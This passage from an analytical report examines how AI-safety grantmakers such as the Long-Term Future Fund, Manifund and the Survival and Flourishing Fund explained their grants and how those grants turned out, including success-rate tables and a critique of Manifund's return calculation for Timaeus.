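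A rough calculation supports her account of the workload. If a useful write-up takes two hours, explaining the 34 grants made in 2020 would have taken 68 hours. Explaining the 263 grants made in the year to March 2023 would have taken 526 hours, more than a sixth of the time one manager estimated the committee worked in a year.

But the workload doesn't explain the lack of later reports as well. Manifund found no narrative report on any period after March 2024, though the fund made only 20 grants in 2025 and could have written up all of them in 40 hours.

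By then, the need for donations may have had more effect on how much the managers published. Bergal expected reports to become more frequent as the fund raised more of its own money. In 2023, when the fund was short of cash, the managers published far more than in previous years, and the reports stopped after the shortage eased. Donors might have got more explanations by making them a condition of giving.

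The last report did make disagreements easier to see than the 2019 format had. Linchuan Zhang wrote all six explanations, and the managers who had investigated the grants checked them, so an enthusiast was no longer the only person describing each grant. One grant of $99,330 went to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. The investigator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers who had looked at it closely were not convinced. Some managers worried that the group had taken on too many projects, or that weak websites would give newcomers a poor impression of the field.

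The grant passed in a vote. Zhang and colleagues explained that the fund leaned toward approval when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, because projects that everyone mildly likes are less likely to become great successes. An applicant who knew only that the fund averaged scores could not have guessed this. Zhang also warned that the six grants were probably not representative of the rest.

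### Manifund's comments

Manifund's regrantors explain their decisions in comments beside the proposals they fund. The eight projects that received the most regranting money in the 2025 cycle had 25 contributions, counting each regrantor once per project. Manifund's dashboard shows a comment for 19 of them. The six contributions without a comment ranged from $50 to $30,000.

Many comments are short and enthusiastic, but some include reservations or disclosures. In the comment on his grant to Lightcone, Marius Hobbhahn wrote that he had meant his budget for individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, but thought Lightcone's event venue was worth supporting anyway. A donor who had chosen Hobbhahn for his knowledge of scheming could see that the money had gone elsewhere and ask him about it. Lauren Mangla, who gave Lightcone $50,000, disclosed that Mangla's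 employer, the AI Futures Project, was working with Lightcone on new projects.

The comments are less informative about projects that regrantors turned down. An unfunded proposal may have a serious flaw, or no regrantor may have read it.

### Amounts without reasons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes more precise figures than anyone else but gives no reasons for its decisions. For each grant in 2025, it lists the amount from each track, any earlier Speculation Grant, the receiving charity and a purpose, which is always some version of "general support".

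Readers can infer some of the recommenders' views from the figures. FAR AI, a research organisation, received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which suggests that many recommenders liked it moderately. The Secure AI Project had already received $520,000 in speculation funding when the round's recommendation came to only $383,000, so the recommenders evidently valued it less than the earlier grantmakers had. But another donor can't tell whether the recommenders had found a problem or just thought the project had enough money.

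The Survival and Flourishing Fund's second list shows what the recommenders would support with another $5 million or $15 million, which makes it more useful to donors than the main list. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence is missing from the main list but would have received $360,000 of the first extra $5 million. The Fund asks anyone who makes a significant donation because of the list to get in touch, so that it can learn whether publishing it is useful.

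Recommenders can choose to publish their reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz described his first round in 2021 and wrote long guides for donors, each called *The Big Nonprofits Post*, in 2024 and 2025. He was planning a third in the summer of 2026. The guides are one recommender's advice about where to give, so they don't show the reasoning of the other 11 people in a round.

On Lightcone Commons, evaluators write for each other and for funders, and whoever writes an assessment decides which participants can see it. Participants must be trusted to keep what they read confidential. Funders can therefore read criticism that evaluators would not want to publish, while applicants and small donors see only what participants choose to make public.

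### Anonymous grantees and anonymous judges

Bergal also stopped requiring grantees to appear in the Long-Term Future Fund's public records, and thought this brought in better applications. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees asked the fund to leave them out. In the next 11 months, 13 asked to be left out and another 25 to be anonymous. Those 38 grantees received $1.3 million, about a fifth of the total the managers recommended.

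Zhang had doubts about this option. It was meant for people with sensitive personal circumstances or dangerous information, but some grantees may have used it because having their funding made public can be a nuisance. Another manager disagreed. One of the six write-ups covers an anonymous $17,000 grant for research on the security of new biotechnology. Zhang thought it might be the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year. The two advisers who supported it are also anonymous, so readers have to take almost all of this on trust.

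Some of the judges at the Survival and Flourishing Fund are anonymous, including two of the twelve recommenders in 2026. If those two had average shares of the money, they directed almost $9 million between them. Naming them would not help outsiders very much, because the Fund reports amounts by track rather than by recommender. For example, all three Fairness Track recommenders in 2025 were named, but outsiders can't tell whether one of them directed the whole $195,000 that the track gave to the AI & Democracy Foundation or all three shared in it.

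Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz know who the recommenders are and can question them. Because the money is theirs, secrecy is easier to justify than at a fund that asks the public for donations. A small donor to the Long-Term Future Fund had hardly any way to find out how the managers thought except through their public explanations.

### Are write-ups worth the trouble?

Good write-ups help applicants as well as donors. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $150,000 in 2019 and got $70,000. Habryka explained that he was worried because nobody worked on Metaculus full-time, and said he might recommend the full amount if it found a capable leader. Few rejected or partly funded applicants get such clear advice.

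But this openness can also hurt applicants. One 2019 entry quotes an applicant on burnout and a disability, and adds that Habryka would be unlikely to support a renewal without an exciting new project. A future employer could easily find the quote and the comment. Publishing reasons for rejections would do even more harm, which is a good argument for the fund's later use of invented examples.

Part-time grantmakers may also soften what they write because of their other jobs. When Habryka recommended $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, he was technically its employee and worked in the same building. He criticised the organisation at length, but said he was slightly reluctant to speak harshly of individuals there. Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had to add that her write-ups did not represent it and that applicants should not treat them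 as a sign of what it would fund.

Public criticism seems to have been a smaller problem. Some readers questioned the April 2019 grants so sharply that others feared the managers would stop explaining their grants. Habryka said afterwards that he was happy with the discussion overall, so the criticism probably wasn't why he later wrote less.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post about Lightcone Commons asked whether applicants should study past winners or whether evaluators would see that as gaming the system. This is harder to assess because it depends on what the applicants copy. Habryka hoped the fund would support more people who followed Turner's path, and anyone who copied Turner would have had to work through difficult textbooks and publish original ideas. But an applicant could copy the wording of a successful application in an afternoon, and the evaluator would learn nothing from it.

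A fund could keep most of the benefits by explaining a random sample of its grants. At two hours each, 30 write-ups a year would take 60 hours, about 2% of the committee's time in 2023. Random selection would also stop managers from explaining only the grants they were proud of, though they would still need to leave out some private details.

### The Transformative AI Fund's promise

Grantmakers with full-time staff are not always open about their decisions. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview says it sends reports on its private funds directly to donors, who must give over $100,000 to take part. It presents this privacy as an advantage in choosing what to support.

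EA Funds has promised more for the Transformative AI Fund. Its quarterly reports are supposed to break down the grants by size and cause area, assess their impact and include representative write-ups. Grants that the fund and the grantee agree to keep private will appear only in the totals. The first report is due before the end of 2026, and Manifund had not found it by November 1.

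## How did the Long-Term Future Fund's grants turn out?

The Long-Term Future Fund explained many of its grants when it made them, but apparently never published a systematic review of what they achieved. In 2021 an outside researcher rated the results of 23 early grants, and in 2023 an outside organisation that advises donors examined how the fund chose its grants. Managers and critics have also named grants they thought went well or badly.

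### Ratings of the 2018 and 2019 grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked at the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. Before then, most of the fund's money had gone to established organisations, with little explanation. These two rounds had write-ups he could compare with the results, and the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

He did a brief search for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and followed up on some of the grants. Without having seen the applications, he judged each grant by whether the grantee had achieved the purpose given in the write-up, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

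| Rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because he thought he had a conflict of interest. People had told him things about some of the grantees that they didn't expect him to use in an evaluation.

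If the top two ratings count as success, the success rate depends heavily on the six grants he could find little about:

| Treatment of the six unclear grants | Share of grants that succeeded | Share of money that went to successes |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 65% (11 of 17) | 63% |
| Counted as failures | 48% (11 of 23) | 41% |
| Counted as successes | 74% (17 of 23) | 76% |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is lower than his own count implies. He may have included the five grants he didn't rate, since the 11 successes made up 39% of all 28 grants and received 33% of the money.

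Counting the unclear cases as failures is probably too harsh. Sempere was at first inclined to do this, but he followed up and found that some grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. The unclear grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the others, so it would have been worth spending more time on them.

Sempere published only two of his assessments. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year, and rated the grant more successful than expected. He added that it matters more whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, which is much harder to measure.

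The other was of a $50,000 grant for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for effective altruists and people interested in rationality. Its website was in Russian, so Sempere relied mostly on the organiser's account. The grant had kept the centre open until 2020, when it became financially independent. It then moved its events online and had 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected. These ratings only measure whether grantees did what the fund managers hoped, so a donor could accept all of this and still doubt that a community centre in Moscow does much for the long-term future.

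Sempere kept the other 21 assessments private because a bad review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and because his judgments might be wrong. He showed them to some of the fund's managers, and a few found them at least somewhat useful. Another reader of the private version said that regular readers of the two forums could have guessed most of the ratings. This might mean that good grantees are easy to recognise, or that Sempere, who had only a short time for each grantee, was partly rating their reputations.

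He also noticed that grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better. This suggests people should show what they can do before getting funding, though that would exclude anyone who can't afford to work unpaid. Grants for workshops and conferences generally delivered what they promised.

### Why Giving What We Can relied on the fund

Giving What We Can recommends charities and funds to donors. Its researchers decide which evaluators and grantmakers to trust, rather than assessing most charities directly. In 2023 they made the Long-Term Future Fund one of their top-rated funds and planned to give it half the money in their own Risks and Resilience Fund.

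The researchers asked the fund for information, identified the questions most likely to change their decision, and discussed their views with the fund's managers as they went. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* gives three reasons for the decision. The fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, it could use a lot more money, and the researchers knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks.

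The researchers also thought the managers needed to record more and better reasoning about their grants, from a wider range of people, and to answer applicants faster. In their view, both problems came mainly from the managers' difficulty in keeping up with applications.

The published findings don't include a count of successful grants. They support the claim that the managers had a sensible method and good applicants to choose from, which is a reason to expect good results but isn't evidence of them. The researchers spent only about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. They also had limited access to information, partly because the fund wasn't designed with outside evaluation in mind.

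The other half of the money went to a fund run by Longview. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, compared it with the Long-Term Future Fund. Longview made fewer and larger grants, spent more time on each, and its process had less room for improvement. The Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to support projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Townsend couldn't tell which fund would do more good with an extra dollar, and noted that experts in this field often disagree about whether a grant does more good than harm.

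One donor had taken the recommendation to mean that the fund was comparable to GiveWell, which bases its global health recommendations on detailed cost-effectiveness estimates. Townsend, who had also written the report on the Long-Term Future Fund, replied that the recommendations were only as good as the evaluators available in each field. A donor who was very worried about AI might reasonably choose a fund in that field over a more thoroughly checked one in global health.

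*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed the Long-Term Future Fund among Giving What We Can's next priorities for re-evaluation, but the fund closed first. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can's researchers said they could not apply their 2023 conclusion to the Transformative AI Fund, because it has a new team and a different scope. Parikh had given much the same reason for not passing on the old fund's name. The researchers plan to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, when it should have made enough grants to examine.

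### The managers' favourites and a missing video game

When Bergal stepped down as chair in 2023, she named seven grantees that stood out to her as "great":

- Manifold Markets, the prediction market company
- AXRP, a podcast of interviews about AI safety research
- Robert Miles
- the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters and subject experts debated the chances of various catastrophes
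- David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety
- Vanessa Kosoy, who does mathematical research on alignment
- SERI MATS, the training program now called MATS

The list shows that the managers gave early support to some people and organisations that later became well known. But a chair choosing favourites from hundreds of grants could name seven even if most of the others had achieved nothing.

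The same problem affects lists of failures. In 2024 a critic went through the public grants database and picked out a July 2022 grant of $100,000 to a small company, Lone Pine Games. The grant was for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later the critic could find no trace of the game. The critic claimed to have found many similar cases, including independent researchers who had published nothing, but did not say how many grants had gone well.

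The manager who had investigated the grant agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said the fund probably wouldn't make it again. Good opportunities had been hard to find in mid-2022 because so much money was available, and most early-stage projects of this kind fail. Someone else at the fund believed the company had worked the hours it had agreed to.

The managers then disagreed about whether a finished game would have been worth the money. One pointed to *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. It attracted over 450,000 players in its first 11 days, but this manager knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it. The manager who had backed Lone Pine Games knew several people who had learned important ideas from *Universal Paperclips*, and guessed that it would have been worth more than $100,000.

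*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Zhang, 2023) gives a less flattering view of the fund's results. It describes anonymised applications that Zhang had seen funders turn down, many of which other funders later supported. One applicant had produced no results from an earlier research grant, not even negative ones, and had given no explanation. Another had produced results too mediocre to justify more money, which Zhang thought was perhaps the most common reason for rejection among the examples.

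The managers were therefore familiar with disappointing grants, as they should be at a fund that takes risks. But Zhang gives no numbers. The managers also learned most about the grantees who came back for more money, and someone who used a grant to get a good job might never have applied again.

Zhang also describes a case where caution would have been a mistake. While Zhang was looking into minor warning signs about an applicant, another grantmaker funded the project, apparently without making the same checks. As far as Zhang could tell later, none of the worries came true.

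### One grant can outweigh a hundred

If EA Funds is right to rely on hits-based giving, a success rate is a poor measure of a fund.

Suppose that one grant in 100 does 1,000 units of good and each of the others does 1 unit. The average is about 11 units, and the best grant accounts for 91% of the total. An evaluator who picks 23 grants at random has a 79% chance of missing the big successes, and would then estimate the average at 1 unit. If the sample includes one big success, the estimate is about 44 units. Both estimates are far from the true average, even if the evaluator measures every grant in the sample perfectly.

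Sempere's categories make this harder to see, because a grant that slightly beat expectations gets the same rating as one that founded an important field. A reader suggested adding a category for extreme successes, and Sempere agreed he would have liked more categories. Another reader noted that a single grant could have produced 99% of the good done, even one rated below expectations.

People also drew opposite conclusions from the success rate. Sempere found 30 to 40% disappointing at first, but thought it might show that the managers were taking the right amount of risk. A reader thought the results were so good that the managers must have been too cautious. Nobody can settle this without knowing how large the successes were.

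An evaluator of a fund like this might do better to study the few most promising grants in depth than to rate every grant quickly, but harmful grants can matter just as much. A commenter on Zhang's post, who worked on Manifund, imagined 100 projects of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing. Funding them all does a net 600 units of good. If instead two do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all does a net 1,000 units of harm. Sempere's lowest rating was "not successful", so his figures don't separate harmful grants from wasted ones.

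### Paying for someone's time

Many of the fund's grants paid for a few months of one person's time. The main result of such a grant may be a skill that the person uses years later in another job, or the discovery that they aren't suited to research. An evaluator who looks for papers after two years will miss both. Sempere's sample included only one grant for learning new skills, so it offers almost no evidence about this kind of grant.

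It is also hard to know what a grantee would have done without the money. Miles was already earning about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, and probably some advertising income. Sempere therefore gave the fund only part of the credit for the videos, though he thought they would still be cheap at 30 cents a view. The grant achieved much less than the view count suggests if Miles would have made most of the videos anyway, but much more if it allowed him to keep making videos for many more years.

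The people best placed to answer these questions often know the grantees. For this reason, Sempere left out five grants, which made up nearly a fifth of the money he could have assessed. Giving What We Can and EA Funds both belonged to Effective Ventures in 2023, so the evaluators were legally part of the same organization as the fund they were evaluating. An outsider would be more independent but would probably understand less of the research.

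### Applicants just above and below the threshold

The fund's managers knew which applicants they had rejected, but nobody has published what became of those people. Comparing them with the grantees could give the best available estimate of what the money achieved, if the comparison only included applications that scored close to the funding threshold.

An applicant who scored 4.5 is likely to do better than one who scored 0, with or without a grant. Applicants who scored 2.8 and 3.0 are much more alike, and their scores may differ only because different managers read their applications. At the August 2023 threshold of 2.9, only the applicant who scored 3.0 would have received money. If applicants just above the threshold did much better afterwards than those just below it, the grants would be the most likely reason.

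The Nonlinear Library, a podcast of forum posts read aloud, included a list of fictional applications that narrowly missed the bar for funding, each based on one to three real ones. One was for $25,000 to continue research on a language model that plays chess, to study how such models work and how to align them. An evaluator would look for real applicants with similar projects and find out whether they continued the research, found another funder or gave up.

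Suppose 100 applicants scored just above the funding threshold and 100 just below it. After two years, 45 of the funded applicants and 35 of the rejected ones have produced useful research. An evaluator who looked only at grantees would report a 45% success rate, but the comparison suggests that only about ten of those successes were due to the grants. At the fund's average of $43,000 per grant, each additional success would have cost about $430,000.

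Some of the 35 would have found money elsewhere, as many of the projects in Zhang's examples did. The comparison is still useful to a donor, who wants to know what difference the fund made given that other funders exist. It would be a bigger problem if managers had raised the scores of applicants they knew and liked, because the two groups would then differ in more than luck.

An evaluator could use the change of threshold as a check by comparing applicants with the same score before and after it. For example, an application that averaged 2.7 would have passed in June 2023 and failed in August.

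The method has two serious limits. Reliably detecting a difference between 45% and 35% would take about 370 applicants in each group, and the fund probably didn't have that many grantees close to the bar. The comparison would also measure only what the weakest successful applications achieved. If most of the fund's value came from a few grants that the managers loved, the marginal grants could look nearly worthless even though the fund as a whole was excellent.

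### How good was the record?

The fund's managers in 2018 and 2019 seem to have been fairly good at choosing people who did roughly what they proposed. By Sempere's standard, about half to two-thirds of the grants he rated succeeded, which is respectable for speculative projects. I would be surprised if a more careful evaluation put the figure below a third.

 But those 23 grants are less than 3% of all the grants the fund made.

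Much less is known about the fund's busiest period, from January 2022 to April 2023, when it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, according to Bergal and colleagues. That was about a third of all the money it ever gave. For most of 2022 the threshold was at its lowest, and the managers had little time for each application. The average grant from those months may well have been weaker than in 2019, though Bergal saw no particular reason to think that quality had declined. Making more grants also gave the fund more chances of a big success.

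EA Funds called the fund "highly impactful" when it closed, and Bergal's best guess was also that its effect had been positive. Both judgments are plausible. The fund was one of the first to make small grants to individuals, and early support for a program like MATS could justify a good part of the $35 million if it would otherwise have started later or stayed smaller. But both judgments come from people who ran or hosted the fund, and neither includes an estimate of what would have happened without its money. The evidence is too weak to show whether a dollar given to the fund did more good than a dollar given to Longview or another large funder.

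It may still be possible to get better evidence. Grantees had to send the fund a progress report every six months, and one manager said in 2024 that publishing better reviews of past grants would be a top priority if there were more time. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that funds spend 2% of their grant money on outside evaluation, which would have been about $240,000 for the 327 grants of 2022 and early 2023.

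## How did regrantors' and recommenders' grants turn out?

Most evidence on how regrantors' grants turned out comes from the programs that gave the regrantors their budgets. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, the evidence is mainly the opinions of people who took part.

### The Future Fund's early verdict

In mid-June 2022, about ten weeks after expanding its regranting program, the FTX Future Fund's staff compared seven outcomes with their expectations. The program had turned up unfamiliar projects and few harmful ones, and had caused little quarrelling over who got a budget. The staff saw "promising signs, but too early to tell" on whether the grants had launched good projects or brought capable people into the field. Few grants looked wasteful yet, though the staff thought some might in retrospect.

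Their firmest conclusions were therefore about how the program ran. It was too early to know what the people it had discovered would achieve. The staff planned to review the quality of the grants after the trial ended that autumn, but FTX collapsed in November. When Manifund launched its own program in 2023, it supported regranting by citing the Future Fund's assessment that the model was very promising for discovering projects and people.

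The collapse also made the grants a poor test of the regrantors' judgment. A project may have stopped in 2023 because the regrantor chose badly or because the founders lost money they had been promised.

Information about the grantees since then is patchy. Elicit, the research assistant that received $5 million through its developer Ought, became a separate company in 2023. Another regrant was a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, whose charitable arm went on to run Manifund, so the Future Fund's regrantors helped to pay for the next regranting program. It is less clear how much good the prediction market does. The Long-Term Future Fund had also supported Manifold, and in June 2023 one of its managers wrote in a note added to the report by Bergal and colleagues that they had "grown more confused about the total impact or value" of that grant. A few months later, Bergal named Manifold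 as one of the fund's great grantees.

### Manifund's six successes

In 2026, while raising money for its next cycle, Manifund published a list of its best early grants. It had asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic AI tool, to rank its past grants, and the list included the tool's top five choices and its eighth. An AI ranking probably favours grantees who have become well known, since they leave the most public evidence. The six choices received about $741,000 in total, roughly a seventh of the money regrantors had given.

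| Grantee | Money and date | Regrantors | What happened next | Other funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000, August 2023 | Hubinger, Kidd, Weinberg, Abramovitch | Merged into Resolution, which received a $160 million grant | None at first; $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that autumn |
| Rob Long | $7,200, October 2023 | Becker | Finished a paper and founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million | None listed |
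| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $2,500 and $25,000, July 2023 | Chen, Abramovitch | Built widely used tools for studying the inside of AI models | $25,000 from Emergent Ventures for Neuronpedia at around the same time |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000, January 2024 | Hendrycks | Became the standard test of whether a model has "unlearned" dangerous knowledge | None listed, but the benchmark cost more than the regrant |
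| ChinaTalk | $38,000, September 2023 to August 2024 | Becker, Hubinger | Grew from a part-time operation to five full-time staff | No earlier outside funder |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | Hume, Hubinger, Abramovitch | Grew from eight people to about 40 and tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic | About $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund beforehand |

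The regrantors probably made the least difference to Apollo. They supplied about 14% of its early funding, after two larger funders had already decided to support it. Manifund finds this grant less exciting than some of the others for the same reason.

The case for WMDP is also weaker than it looks. *The WMDP Benchmark* was published in March 2024, only two months after the regrant, so the project was probably well under way when the money arrived. The paper puts the cost of developing the questions at more than $200,000. The students had been expecting $280,000, but Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs* records that Rachel Weinberg had to cut this to $190,000 because the regrantors had no more money left. The work went ahead despite the cut. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, developed the benchmark with the company Scale AI and more than 20 academic, technical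 and industry partners, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*. With that many partners, the project might well have found the money elsewhere.

ChinaTalk is a more convincing example. Becker said at the time that philanthropists were afraid to fund work on China, partly for political reasons, and that ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, was hoping to rely on subscriptions alone. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, a review for Manifund, Richardson (2025) reports that the newsletter's audience grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers after the first regrant. ChinaTalk also covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media noticed it. With 26,000 subscribers already, it would probably have kept growing without the money, though perhaps with fewer staff. Nobody knows how much its reporting has reduced the risks from AI.

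Long's grant was so small that it needed to achieve very little to be worthwhile. In his comments on Long's *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Becker estimated that interviews, job applications and fundraising would otherwise take up 120 hours of Long's time, and he set the grant at $60 for each of those hours. He disclosed that he had learned of the opportunity because he and Long had been housemates, and conceded that Long did not need the money "in some sense".

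Long later called the grant "absolutely clutch" on his Manifund page and said it had helped him finish a paper with Ethan Perez on using AI systems' self-reports to assess their moral status. He had already been working on that paper. Eleos, which he founded a year later, has carried out a welfare evaluation of the model Claude Opus 4. A grant covering five weeks' pay can't have contributed much to that evaluation, but even a small contribution might justify $7,200.

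Chen funded Neuronpedia as a game, but it succeeded as a research tool. In the game, players tried to explain what individual neurons in an AI model respond to. Chen's $2,500 paid Johnny Lin retroactively for a working version. In a comment on Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers*, Chen praised the website and Lin's record of finishing apps, but had little idea whether the game would help AI safety. Lin later dropped the game and turned the site into a research tool, which supports Manifund's advice to fund people more than projects. The payment couldn't have caused work that was already finished, though it may have encouraged Lin to continue. Bloom's $25,000 paid for something more definite, six months of research by someone who was already working independently.

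### Did Timaeus pay for the whole program?

Manifund makes a much larger claim for Timaeus. In Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), it argues that this one set of grants would more than pay back the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting. The calculation treats a charity's later funding like the rising value of a startup:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all its funders in 2023.
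2. Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026. Manifund credits 20% of this, or $32 million, to Timaeus.
3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. Manifund's $143,000 would therefore have grown to about $7.6 million.

The 20% is fairly cautious, since four of Resolution's seven founding team members came from Timaeus. The other three came from the UK's AI Security Institute. If Timaeus deserved half the credit, the regrants would be worth about $19 million.

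Other parts of the calculation are more generous. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. Counting only the guaranteed part gives a return of 36 times, or $5.15 million, just under what Manifund had spent.

The sum also leaves out dilution. When a startup sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of the company. Manifund assumes that a charity "sells" the same fraction of the credit for its work each year. If that fraction were a fifth, the 2023 donors' share would have shrunk by a fifth in each of the next three years, to about half its original size. Manifund's stake would then be worth $3.9 million.

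The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have paid for the work. Suppose instead that there was some chance of another funder stepping in, and that the regrants achieved nothing if so:

| Version of the calculation | No chance of another funder | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own | $7.6 million | $6.8 million | $3.8 million |
| Guaranteed money only | $5.15 million | $4.6 million | $2.6 million |
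| With dilution of a fifth a year | $3.9 million | $3.5 million | $1.9 million |
| Half the credit to Timaeus | $19.1 million | $17.2 million | $9.5 million |

By Manifund's own figures, the grants were worth the whole program's cost only if the chance that another funder would have supported the work was below about 32%, and it was probably higher. In its 2023 application on Manifund, the team behind Timaeus said it had no other funding yet but had sent similar requests to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Within a few months, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it three times as much as the regrantors had. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway.

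Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded Timaeus, is "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public support helped it win that money. He also says the regrants let the group start months earlier. The table doesn't count this, so its last column is somewhat too harsh. Manifund thinks a few months could be very valuable if AI companies will soon automate their own research, but helping Timaeus start sooner is still different from causing it to exist.

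A more basic problem is that the money an organisation raises doesn't measure the good it does. Coefficient Giving was betting on Resolution's future research, and Resolution says all its research bets could fail. The calculation would give the same result if they did. Coefficient Giving could also have spent the $160 million on other safety work, so the field gained only to the extent that Resolution is better than the alternatives. AI safety funding has grown so much since 2023 that almost any group that survived and attracted a large funder would look like an excellent investment.

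The research is better evidence, though it is harder to assess. Timaeus studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains, and the 2023 grants were meant to test whether this approach was worth pursuing. Based on the papers that followed, Richardson concludes that it was, while admitting to being poorly placed to judge its prospects. On that evidence the regrants look like a good choice, but they can't justify every other grant in the program.

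### The ordinary Manifund grant

Half of the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle were for less than $7,000. Many paid for a conference trip, a few months of programming or part of a larger fundraising appeal. Manifund's dashboard doesn't record results, so a donor has to look up each project separately, and the grantee may not have written a report.

Timaeus received another Manifund grant in 2024, and its results are probably closer to normal. It had asked for $670,000 and got $80,680. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) goes through the four projects it had planned:

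- Work on better tests of AI models fed into a later paper that another funder supported, but Timaeus never published the main project.
- It didn't build its planned detector for "backdoors", hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Someone else completed a similar project.
- Research on how simple solutions might favour deceptive models led to a position paper and a line of work that continues.
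- It never started the project on jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards.

This is a respectable result for 12% of the requested budget. But the report appeared more than a year after the work stopped, so a donor who checked in 2025 might have wrongly concluded that the grant had produced nothing.

Gavin Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research also had mixed results. Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd gave it $9,000, and other donors followed. The survey came out roughly on time but got about half as many upvotes as the previous year's version, and Leech didn't produce a planned report for policymakers. The leftover money went toward the next edition. Knowing all this, Richardson would still have endorsed the grant, but Nanda was less sure it had been particularly good.

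Other grantees reported very little. In the closing report, Farnik wrote only that the previous update was meant to be the last and that the money went on salary. Long apologised for his "ridiculously slow update" even though he had good news to share. People whose projects failed have even less reason to write, so the lack of obvious failures among the published reports isn't very reassuring.

Manifund's list of successes omits some grants that the same people made in the same weeks. Alongside the Neuronpedia grant, Chen gave $500 each to a solar power app for Africa and a robotic limb project, as Manifund announced at the time. Abramovitch, who backed Bloom, also gave $15,000 to a project that combined brain-computer interfaces with a method for steering AI models. These grants may have gone well, but nobody seems to have cited them as evidence for regranting.

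Manifund didn't always wait for results before giving regrantors more money. Within about a month of the 2023 launch, it raised Hubinger's and Abramovitch's budgets by $50,000 each for the "excellent regrants they have initiated so far", according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. Both men later featured prominently on the list of successes. Manifund may have recognised good judgment early, but the extra money also gave the two regrantors more chances to find a success.

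*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders*, an outside assessment, is less enthusiastic. It calls Manifund "somewhat mixed" and the quality of its regrantors extremely variable. Its author thinks several of the best regrantors make few grants, and objects to the choice of someone who had left a research group to start a company that advances AI capabilities. A method that counts later fundraising as success would give such a company the highest rating.

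### What Joel Becker learned

Becker made eight grants worth about $51,000 in his first months as a regrantor in 2023, and reviewed them in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. He had expected his large professional network to be his main advantage, but only one grant came from asking his contacts for recommendations, and only Long's came from private knowledge he would have had anyway. He suspected that he needed to meet people in person more often, and that $50,000 was too little to attract ideas for new organisations.

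He was happier with his choices. He was the first donor to nearly all his grantees, and most of them later received significant funding from others. Three of the eight, including Long, asked for money only because of him. He also turned down some projects he liked, thinking other funders could judge them more easily, and more expert grantmakers funded all of them. This suggests he was fairly good at telling where his money was needed. But one of his grants, $2,500 for a website called The Base Rate Times, was still unclaimed when he wrote.

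Becker used up his best idea quickly, which may be the most useful lesson here. He knew from the first day that he wanted to fund Long, and thought it was by far his best grant. After about the first $10,000, he felt that donors were relying on his taste rather than on anything only he knew. He still thought the later grants were good enough to make, and said he could comfortably give away about $1 million part-time. Even so, for someone in his position, Manifund's argument about a part-timer's first $100,000 may hold only for the first $10,000.

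Becker also doubted that other regrantors had enough good ideas to justify much larger budgets. More than 30% of Manifund's regranting money had gone to MATS, Apollo and the Long-Term Future Fund, and he thought none of them benefited much from regranting. A reader said Open Philanthropy's offer to match donations to the Long-Term Future Fund had given regrantors a reason to pass their budgets on to that fund's committee. Becker accepted this as a fair point, though it doesn't explain the grants to MATS and Apollo.

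### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's results

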